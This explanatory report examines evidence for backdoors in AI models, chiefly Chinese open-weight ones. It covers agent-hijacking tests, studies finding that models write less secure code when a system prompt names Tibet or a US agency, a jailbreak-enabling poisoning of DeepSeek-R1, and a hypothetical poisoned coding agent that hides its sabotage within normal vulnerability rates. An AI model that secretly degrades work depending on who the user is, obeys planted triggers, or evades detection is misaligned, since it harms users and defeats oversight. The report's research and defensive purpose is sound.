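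The tests that come closest to checking for backdoors are for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads. In the tests for CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), these instructions were in simulated emails, calendar events and documents. Testers chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each situation, and none of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system wrote new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

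These results have little bearing on backdoors. An agent could ignore all 31 attacks and still obey a secret string planted by its developer, who might even want it to resist everyone else's instructions. Conversely, the DeepSeek models did badly without showing any sign of a backdoor. NIST reports that agents based on the most secure of them were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions, but anyone could exploit that weakness.

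CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers, so it could have searched more directly with a white-box scanner. It tested a compressed, 8-bit version, which seems to be the one Z.ai serves. That was sensible for measuring ability, but a backdoor can depend on the level of compression, so a test of one version doesn't cover the others. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before the developer's deadline for releasing the model's weights.

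CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% when questioned in English. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so the developer presumably intended at least some of this difference. Deliberate behaviour that depends on a condition fits much of the definition of a backdoor, but this behaviour is hardly secret.

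### Code that changes with the customer

Two companies tested whether a less obvious condition, who the code is for, affects a model's output. The security company CrowdStrike tested the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers ran the weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's online service couldn't affect the results.

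The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The versions differed only in the customer they described, such as a financial institution based in Tibet, and the customer was irrelevant to the task. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model graded the security of the code. Its verdicts on vulnerable code were 91% accurate when compared with a human's on 85 examples.

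DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when no customer was described, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is closer to 43%, or about eight more vulnerable answers per hundred. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code.

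In a follow-up, the researchers combined several of these subjects in a prompt asking for a complete website. The model built a working site with a login form, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Sites the model built for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

In May 2026, Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government, ran a broader but thinner study, *What's in America's Code?*, comparing four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The main comparison added the words "for a United States federal agency" to an otherwise identical system prompt. With those words added, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder scored 130% worse for vulnerabilities, MiniMax M2.5 20% worse and DeepSeek V4-Pro 5% worse. Kimi K2.5 showed no change, and Claude's code improved by 18%. Kimi also had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models (Help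 Net Security, *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*), so a Chinese origin didn't reliably predict insecure code.

The study included good controls, but Booz Allen made limited use of them in what it published. Some prompts named a Chinese government agency, a restaurant or a football fan site instead of the US agency, but the published chart compares prompts naming the US agency only with prompts naming no customer. From the 130% figure alone, a reader can't tell whether Qwen3-Coder writes worse code for the US government in particular or for any government.

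Another control paired requests about China with matching requests about Russia, to test whether models refused because of the subject or because the request involved helping US agencies. Booz Allen writes in the technical appendix that every Chinese model refused the China version in all cases, but its chart shows average refusal rates of 8% to 80% for China-related tasks.

### Could it be chance?

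Language models give different answers to the same prompt, so some differences between customers will arise by chance. CrowdStrike's design gives 250 responses for each customer. If the responses were independent and the customer made no difference, a gap as large as the one for Tibet would occur about 3% of the time. With about 120 customers to compare, three or four would show such a gap by chance, even though a 3% probability would usually count as significant in a single comparison. CrowdStrike doesn't describe correcting for this.

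The overall pattern is harder to explain by chance than any single result. The subjects with significant results included those the Chinese government is most sensitive about, as the researchers had largely expected. A smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers showed much the same biases, often more strongly.

Booz Allen's figures are less certain. The company made 3,389 test runs but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, because models refused so many requests. If these were spread evenly over the five models and 27 descriptions of the customer, each combination had seven or eight programs. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, but its charts show neither the number of programs behind each bar nor a margin of error.

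With samples this small, chance alone can produce large percentage changes. Suppose a few programs for an unnamed customer contain five flaws in total, and the same number of programs for a US agency contain 12, a 140% increase. If each flaw were equally likely to land in either group, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in seven. It would happen even more often if several flaws came from one badly written program, as they often do. The 5% and 20% changes could easily be noise. The result for Qwen3-Coder is more credible because another company later found a gap in the same direction.

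An ordinary acceptance test would miss the effect. According to Booz Allen, most companies try each version of a prompt once before they buy. A tester would need about 400 programs for each customer to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 19% rate of vulnerable code from a 27.2% rate. The tester would also have to think of comparing customers.

### Sabotage or a side effect of censorship

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike's researchers suggest the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in others. Training a model to respond negatively to Falun Gong might unintentionally make it respond negatively to any request that mentions Falun Gong, including a request for code.

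DeepSeek-R1's refusals support a link with censorship. It declined to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes it planned the task in detail in its written reasoning, then refused in one line. No outside filter was in place, so the refusal had to come from the model's weights. A model with such conflicting training could plausibly write worse code when it doesn't refuse.

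Booz Allen recorded a similar case in MiniMax M2.5. When asked for missile-telemetry software, the model quoted a rule against military assistance in its reasoning but wrote the software anyway, with six references to components that don't exist. The rule covered military work in general, so this case may be unrelated to Chinese politics.

Censorship explains the results for Tibet better than those for US agencies, because an administrator's page for a federal agency isn't a forbidden subject. Qwen3-Coder may have learned a negative association with the US government, or it may have learned from its training examples that government software is often poor. The second possibility would be a natural trojan, which is a shortcut a model learns without anyone planting it.

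Hirundo, a company that sells modified versions of AI models, ran the most direct test of the censorship explanation. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that a version of Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable app for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. With an added instruction to write secure code, the US contractor's apps were still 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's. When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, the risk that users could see one another's private data rose by 28%. Hirundo then removed the model's pro-Party alignment, and all three gaps disappeared. On ten other coding tasks, the altered model produced working apps as often as the original.

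This experiment changes the suspected cause, which neither of the earlier studies did. But it doesn't rule out a planted backdoor, because unrelated training can remove backdoors too, as pirate training did in most of the Llama models. Hirundo could strengthen its case by retraining another copy just as heavily on something non-political. If the gap survived in that copy, the political alignment would be a much more likely cause. Hirundo profits if customers believe its treatment works, but it has published the altered model, so others can check.

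A model derived from a Chinese one doesn't necessarily inherit these problems. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment in which the US company CTGT trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts and found that the censorship hadn't carried over. CrowdStrike's smaller model had also learned from a DeepSeek model's answers, but it kept the coding bias. The two experiments measured different behaviour and used different training data, so both results could be right.

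### Why behaviour rarely proves intent

A tester sees what a model does, and the same behaviour can have several causes. Let $B$ be the observed behaviour. The odds that someone planted it, as opposed to its being a side effect, are

$$\frac{P(\text{planted}\mid B)}{P(\text{side effect}\mid B)}=\frac{P(B\mid\text{planted})}{P(B\mid\text{side effect})}\times\frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{side effect})}.$$

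The first fraction on the right measures how much the behaviour should change a tester's mind. If sabotage and clumsy censorship are equally likely to produce weaker code when a request mentions Tibet, the fraction is 1, and CrowdStrike's result does not change the odds. If a model sends passwords to a private server only after a particular string of 20 random characters, the fraction is very large, because no known accident of training would produce that behaviour.

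The details of CrowdStrike's results are only weak evidence for any one cause. In one example, the code for a Tibetan bank had serious security flaws, but it also wasn't valid PHP, as requested, and a saboteur would presumably want the code to run. On the other hand, a careful saboteur might aim for a small increase in flaws, and a developer who wanted to be able to deny sabotage would choose a payload that looks like a side effect. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack in which Chinese intelligence poisons an American coding agent and keeps its rate of vulnerabilities within the normal range.

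Contact with a suspicious server can also be ambiguous. When Alibaba's Qwen model tried to upload something to a server in Beijing, some people suspected a backdoor. The security company Check Point replayed the moment 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Replays can measure how often an action recurs, and changing one detail at a time can identify what triggers it. But frequency alone doesn't show why the model acted. A model might produce a Chinese address because such addresses were common in its training data. An action that recurs only four or five times in 64 replays could be an occasional mistake, but it could also be a backdoor, since the weakened backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents worked about that often.

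Better evidence of intent would usually come from outside the model. Training examples that pair the trigger with the payload would show how the model learned the behaviour, though an outsider might have planted them. Investigators could identify who did it from internal messages, an employee's testimony, a server belonging to the attacker, or a break-in that exploited the exact flaw the model kept writing. If the developer had saved copies of the model during training, investigators could also check whether the behaviour appeared during the political training or at another point.

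### No confirmed case from a developer

By early December 2026, no public evidence had confirmed that a developer hid a backdoor in a major released model. In July, Albergotti wrote that solid evidence had never established that Chinese models contained the data-stealing backdoors officials feared. Viola Zhou of Rest of World reported in August that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026).

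Booz Allen's finding that the models "did not generate backdoors" refers to secret entrances in the code the models wrote, not to hidden behaviour in the models themselves. Booz Allen adds that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally.

The closest to a confirmed case is the reported poisoning of DeepSeek-R1 by an outsider, Pliny the Liberator. Banerjee and Aarne call it a successful backdoor, but they cite an article that Pliny co-wrote. The payload only let users bypass the model's restrictions and did not steal their data.

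The lack of confirmed cases is more reassuring if investigators would have been likely to find a backdoor. Suppose a company thought there was a 5% chance that a certain model had one. If investigators would find it 90% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If they would find it only 10% of the time, the chance is still about 4.5%.

The first figure may be nearer the truth for a crude backdoor, meaning one with a common trigger and an obvious payload. Someone would probably have found it, because millions of people use these models and a researcher or rival company that exposed a backdoor would become famous. The second figure is more realistic for a backdoor with a rare trigger or a subtle payload.

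There is also little sign that anyone has searched thoroughly. Microsoft is the only major cloud provider that has publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 Just Security article by a former State Department official. Microsoft now warns in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly, including open-weight Chinese ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". Researchers who study backdoor scanners do examine public models, but often as examples of clean ones. Zeng and colleagues used 103 public models this way, so they would have counted any correct detection of a real backdoor in them as a false positive.

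The public has no better proof that American models are free of backdoors than it has for Chinese models, and outsiders can't scan the weights of closed American models.

### Whether a standard can cover backdoors

Booz Allen wants the US government to ban Chinese models from its own systems and from critical infrastructure. An article in Just Security argues that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary, and that nobody can take back weights people have already downloaded. It proposes testing models first, then writing a standard, then setting restrictions based on the results. NIST could write the standard as voluntary guidance, and government contracts could later require it, as they did with NIST's rules for protecting sensitive information. About $60 million a year would pay for CAISI to test models regularly.

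The article lists what such a standard could measure, including jailbreaks, agent hijacking, ideological alignment and "the presence of backdoors". A model that passed "would be considered safe". The article doesn't explain how a tester would measure the presence of a backdoor.

Of the items on that list, Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), consider political bias fairly easy to detect, because it shows up whenever a tester asks about the right subjects. They expect black-box tests to miss backdoors, also on the list, because backdoors can stay dormant throughout an evaluation. White-box methods often do better, but attackers can design backdoors to evade them.

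Checking the training data doesn't solve the problem either. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker who needs 250 documents (about 287,000 tokens) to get through can publish a thousand times as many, which would still be only 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens that might go into a very large model. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that every approach to verifying a model's integrity is significantly underdeveloped. They recommend new government research programmes on detection and, in the meantime, using models under restrictions that don't depend on trusting them.

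The experiments support Banerjee and Aarne on what testers can currently measure. Microsoft's team could measure how often its scanner finds one kind of backdoor, but that rate doesn't establish whether a particular model has one.

The two positions are closer on what the government should do. Banerjee and Aarne also want NIST to write voluntary standards, although theirs would mainly cover how developers protect a model while building and running it. A testing standard could still be useful if it required specific comparisons and dropped the promise that passing models are safe. For example, CAISI could repeat CrowdStrike's comparison on every major release, with enough programs for each customer to rule out chance and with graders who can't see whom the code is for. That would expose a model that writes worse code for US agencies, whatever the reason, but it would expose the year trigger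 only if testers also varied the date.
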